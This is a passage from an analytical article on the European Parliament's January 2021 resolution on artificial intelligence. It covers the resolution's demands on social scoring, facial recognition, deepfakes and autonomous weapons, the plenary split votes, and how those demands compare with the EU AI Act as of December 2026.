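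Paragraphs 53 and 71, which are nearly identical, urge member states to assess the risks of AI before automating the exercise of public power, particularly in the justice system, and to consider safeguards such as supervision by a qualified professional and rules of professional ethics. The wording probably began in Andreas Schwab's draft for the Internal Market Committee. Members then proposed it in both Legal Affairs and Civil Liberties, and Legal Affairs accepted both proposals. The safeguards appear a third time at the end of paragraph 58, with a reference to a 2018 directive that is really about how governments regulate professions.

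### Surveillance, social scoring and deepfakes

The demands on surveillance differ a great deal in strength, and press coverage tended to make them sound alike.

| Practice | Paragraph | Demand | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass social scoring | 72 | An explicit ban on its use by public authorities to restrict citizens' rights | Scoring by companies, or scoring that restricts no rights |
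| Facial recognition | 56 | The Commission should assess a moratorium and, depending on the results, consider one | All current uses, until the Commission acts |
| Deepfakes | 76 | A duty on creators to label them, and strict limits on electoral use | Labelled deepfakes outside elections |
| Mass surveillance | 72 | Control in accordance with international law | Surveillance that meets that condition |

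Social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour, is the only practice in the table that the report wants banned. The ban in paragraph 72 covers only large-scale scoring by a public authority for the purpose of limiting rights. The European Parliament's press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, left out the last condition and described a ban on public authorities using "highly intrusive social scoring applications". A city that gave discounts to well-behaved residents would break the ban described in the press release, but perhaps not the one in paragraph 72.

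The report asks the Commission to study the effects of a moratorium, or temporary halt, on facial recognition and then to consider one, but it does not itself call for a moratorium or a ban. The moratorium would cover use by public authorities in public spaces, schools and health care premises, and by police in semi-public spaces such as airports. It would last until the technology fully complied with fundamental rights, gave unbiased results and came with strict safeguards against misuse. EPIC, an American privacy group that campaigns against face surveillance, overstated the report's position in *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021), which reported that Parliament was "proposing a moratorium".

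An earlier proposal was stronger. Amendment 57 in the Civil Liberties Committee asked the Commission to consider an "absolute ban" on facial recognition in public spaces, schools and care settings, and a moratorium on its use by police in semi-public places. The committee reduced the ban to a moratorium and called for a study before either measure. Breyer's complaint about public spaces goes too far if it means that the report recommends facial recognition there. It is fair to object that the report would let facial recognition continue while the Commission considers the matter, but that wording was also in the opinion he had supported.

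Deepfakes are realistic fake photos, recordings or videos. Paragraph 76 links them to blackmail, false news and the manipulation of elections, and calls for research so that detection keeps up with misuse. Its main remedy is to require creators to state that the material is not original. Advertisers and satirists could easily comply, but a blackmailer would not. The paragraph puts no duty on the platforms that spread the material or the companies that make the tools.

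Patryk Jaki drafted the Civil Liberties opinion from which all these passages come, but they are not his work alone, just as the whole report is not Lebreton's alone. Members added new paragraphs on deepfakes and facial recognition to Jaki's short draft. They also changed its paragraph on crime. One proposed version of that paragraph sought assurance that AI would not lead to the unjustified blocking of views expressed online. The adopted opinion instead states the principle that what is illegal offline is illegal online, which Legal Affairs copied into paragraph 66.

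Although the report's title excludes criminal justice, paragraph 66 is about fighting crime and paragraph 70 is about principles for AI in criminal justice. Both came from Civil Liberties, the committee that handles policing. Paragraph 68, from an amendment in Legal Affairs, leaves open whether to delegate part of law enforcement decisions to AI while a human keeps control of the final one. Wahl (2021), a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, noted in *EP Input on AI* that the resolution does not focus on AI in criminal justice but makes several statements about AI in justice generally. Wahl also read it as giving defendants an appeal decided without AI, which combines two provisions. Paragraph 73 covers appeals in court and does not exclude AI from them. The right to a challenge without AI is in paragraph 58, on decisions by public authorities,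 and would help a defendant only if courts count as public authorities. Parliament's separate resolution on AI in criminal law, in October 2021, went further on police facial recognition, calling outright for a moratorium.

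## The plenary vote of January 2021 and what became of the report

Parliament voted on the report on 20 January 2021 without debating it. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2021) lists debates that day on subjects including the new American president, housing and tax havens, but none on AI. Members had until 14.15 to vote, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes of the sitting of Wednesday 20 January 2021* (2021), and the President read out the results that evening. Lebreton spoke in the chamber that afternoon, but about workers' right to disconnect outside working hours.

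### Amendment 1 and the split votes

For an own-initiative report of this kind, Parliament's rules allow only the rapporteur or a tenth of all members to propose changes in plenary. Requests for a separate vote on one paragraph, or a split vote on parts of it, also need the backing of a tenth of members. Political groups cannot do any of this in their own name, which is presumably why the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021) attributes Amendment 1 and every such request to "MEPs". Parliament had 705 members, so the amendment and each request needed at least 71 backers, who may have come from one large group or several.

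Amendment 1 would have changed paragraph 72, on mass surveillance and social scoring. Parliament rejected it by 454 votes to 223. The voting results do not include its wording, but they use a D to mark amendments that delete a paragraph. This one has no D, so its sponsors apparently wanted to rewrite the paragraph. They may have wanted a stricter rule on mass surveillance, which paragraph 72 only subjects to international law, but this is a guess.

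| Text | What members voted on | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, first part | Human oversight, transparency and explainability | 668 | 2 | 23 |
| 22, second part | Independent audits, stress tests and a supervisory authority | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| 28, first part | International agreement on autonomous weapons, through the UN talks | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| 28, second part | An EU role in harmonising national approaches to military AI | 571 | 71 | 51 |
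| 33 | The whole paragraph, in the passage on LAWS | 396 | 274 | 23 |
| 34, first part | The paragraph without the last-resort clause | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| 34, second part | The last-resort clause | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| 37 | Authorisation procedures for LAWS | 362 | 301 | 30 |
| 50 | The whole paragraph, the last in the military part | 417 | 215 | 61 |
| 56, first part | A request to consider a moratorium on facial recognition | 556 | 103 | 34 |
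| 56, second part | A study of the moratorium's effects first | 345 | 323 | 25 |
| 72 | Amendment 1 | 223 | 454 | 16 |
| Whole resolution | | 364 | 274 | 52 |

All the disputed passages survived, but some of the votes were close. The request on paragraph 34 isolated the words that made LAWS lawful as a last resort, so that members could delete them and keep the ban on systems beyond human control. Those words would have been removed if 24 of their supporters had voted against them. Paragraph 37, on authorising LAWS, also treats these weapons as usable. If members had rejected both the last-resort clause and paragraph 37, the resolution would have come much closer to a full ban, and most of the contradiction in its treatment of LAWS would have disappeared.

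The vote on facial recognition was closer still. The second part of paragraph 56 called for a study before the Commission considered a moratorium, and 323 members voted against it. They were not necessarily defending the technology, since removing that part would have left a request to consider a moratorium straight away. Only 103 members voted against the rest of the paragraph, so at least 220 of the 323 objected to the study but not to the moratorium request itself. If twelve members had changed sides, the request would have passed without the study.

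Paragraph 22 is different, because deleting its second part would have weakened the report. That part provides for an independent authority to audit high-risk AI used by public bodies or the military, and some members may have seen this as an intrusion on national defence. The 257 votes against the first part of paragraph 28 are harder to explain. That part refers autonomous weapons to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, and describes the talks there as an attempt to "regulate" the technology. Supporters of a ban could have objected to either point.

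### Objections to the text or to the party

The results give only totals for the whole chamber, but these limit how the groups could have voted. Lebreton's group, ID, had about 75 members, so at least about 290 of the 364 votes in favour came from outside it. The 274 votes against must have included members of at least two groups, because even the largest, the EPP, had fewer than 190 members.

The report was unusually contested. Six other reports put to a final vote in the same session, on subjects from the European Arrest Warrant to transport networks, drew between 8 and 139 votes against. Given the cordon sanitaire, aversion to Lebreton's party could plausibly explain some of the difference. ID fared badly with proposals in its own name in the session of 19 to 21 January. Its alternative resolution on cultural heritage won 90 votes, and Parliament rejected 17 of its 18 amendments to a report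 on the monitoring of EU law.

But the votes on individual paragraphs suggest that much of the opposition was about the text. More members voted against the last-resort clause, the authorisation procedures and the facial recognition study than against the resolution as a whole. At least 49 of those who opposed the study did not vote against the resolution. If hostility to the rapporteur had been the main cause, the final vote should have drawn more opposition than the disputed clauses, because some members would have accepted the wording but refused to endorse its author. The first part of paragraph 22 received 668 votes in favour, so members were not boycotting the text on principle. Some may still have voted against the whole report because of Lebreton's party. The two motives could also combine, because a text with a few bad clauses is easier to reject when a political opponent will take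 the credit for it.

Patrick Breyer's statement that day was an objection to the text, at least in what it said about courts and public spaces.

### Reception

Lebreton took credit for the text in a statement on 21 January, whose headline called it "the RN report", after the initials of his party. The label was politically useful but described the text poorly, since many of its paragraphs came from other committees and from a Socialist shadow rapporteur. According to *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he welcomed the vote and believed the resolution would shape future EU regulation of AI.

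The same commentary mistakenly dates the vote to January 2020, attributes it to the Legal Affairs Committee, and treats the committee's December vote as a separate resolution. It is mostly summary, with little analysis of whether the rules would work.

Parliament's publicity changed between the two votes. In December its press release led with human control over LAWS, but in January it put an EU strategy "prohibiting" LAWS among its headline points. The plenary had not changed the wording of the paragraphs on weapons, so only the emphasis differed. That shift probably explains the two descriptions that Janes published.

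Coverage elsewhere was mostly specialised. Janes wrote about the weapons, Biometric Update and EPIC about facial recognition, and Wahl about criminal justice. The conflict between the clauses on LAWS attracted little attention.

On 22 January, a Council note listed the resolution fifth among the acts that the European Parliament had adopted at the session, for the Council to take note of. The Commission replied on 9 July, according to the European Parliament's procedure file. Its agreement with Parliament gives it three months to report on what it has done about a resolution's requests, but this reply took five and a half. Parltrack lists the reply's reference, SP(2021)223, for a resolution on tax havens from the same session as well, so the Commission probably answered several resolutions in one document. The reply came too late to affect the Commission's proposal for an AI law, which it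 had already published.

In November 2021, Parliament's special committee on AI published a draft report, *Projet de rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle à l'ère du numérique* (2021), by Axel Voss, a German EPP member. It dealt with AI policy as a whole. Lebreton's party also returned to the subject. The Patriots for Europe Foundation's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025) contains the proceedings of a colloquium held in Paris in June 2023. Lebreton, who had left Parliament before the volume came out, is not among the Rassemblement National MEPs named at the front.

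A national contact point added the resolution to an international database of AI policies in July 2025, as the OECD's *Resolution on AI* (2025) shows. But the database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, so an entry in it is weak evidence that anyone has used the text.

### The AI Act

The best test of Lebreton's prediction is the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, three months after the plenary vote. Lebreton's resolution could have influenced the proposal but probably didn't, because the Commission had been preparing legislation since at least its White Paper of February 2020. In its account of Parliament's work on AI, the proposal's explanatory memorandum mentions the October 2020 resolutions on ethics, liability and copyright, and later work on criminal law and education, but not Lebreton's resolution.

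As a member of the Legal Affairs Committee, Lebreton could also influence the AI Act more directly by proposing amendments. He, Jean-Paul Garraud and Gunnar Beck, the same three ID members who had voted for his report in committee, proposed one to the opening recital, on the Act's purpose (European Parliament, 2022).

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its rules take effect in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments that postpone part of the law. The main delay moves most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from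 August 2027 to August 2028. High-risk systems include those that help judges interpret the law or public bodies decide who gets benefits, so the delay affects much of what Lebreton's report called state authority.

In 2021 Lebreton, a Rassemblement National member, had put his name to a call for more European rules on AI. Five years later his party's group, Patriots for Europe, was asking for fewer. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that it was one of several groups that thought the changes did not go far enough in simplifying the law. The Greens and the Left thought there was no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail".

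### Five demands compared with the position in December 2026

The demand for common European rules that include military AI failed. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble gives two reasons: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and public international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The first reason is consistent with Lebreton's insistence on respect for national powers. The second is less reassuring, because international law has no specific rules on AI weapons. The international lawyer Thomas Burri argues in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's approach carries vague ethical principles into domestic law and sidelines international law. If he is right, the EU went in almost the opposite direction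 from the report, which was about interpreting international law. The report had also asked the Commission to adopt its definition of an AI system, but the Act's final definition follows the OECD's.

The law on social scoring is closer to the report's position. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited scoring people on their behaviour or personal characteristics where this leads to unjustified harm or harm in an unrelated context. The ban goes further than the report, which was concerned with public authorities, because it also covers companies. The Commission's expert group on AI is a more likely source for the ban than the report, since it recommended banning mass scoring of individuals in 2019, well before Lebreton was appointed.

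Parliament soon replaced its cautious request on facial recognition with a much stronger one. In January 2021, the members who wanted to drop the preliminary study had lost by 22 votes. In October, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in policing by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. ActuIA reported that members wanted to ban private facial recognition databases and to keep automatic recognition out of public spaces and border control. Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, reported that the EPP voted against the resolution with seven exceptions, while S&D, Renew and the Greens supported it.

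The Act is a compromise between these positions. It has no general moratorium, but it bans the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except to find victims, stop serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in serious crimes. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The October resolution contains a similar demand about private databases and the January text does not, so if either resolution influenced these rules, it was more likely October's.

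The report and the law are closest on deepfake labelling. Since August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose that the material is artificial, with lighter requirements for art and satire. The report would have applied this duty to all creators, whereas the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. The Act also lacks the strict limits on electoral deepfakes that the report requested. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already included a labelling duty, but the timing is the only sign of a link to the report, and labelling was an obvious remedy that the Commission could have chosen independently. The 2026 amendments add a ban on "nudification" applications, which produce fake nude images of real people. Agence Europe reported that the Greens and the Left welcomed the ban as a significant step.

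No treaty on autonomous weapons was in force in December 2026. In 2023 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. They gave it until the convention's review conference in November 2026, but that conference works by consensus, and a new protocol would bind only the states that ratified it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, does not cover national defence. Many governments in the UN talks now favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, much as Lebreton's July draft did. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a version of this in May 2021, and its long experience with the law of war makes it a far more plausible influence on those governments than a resolution of the European Parliament.
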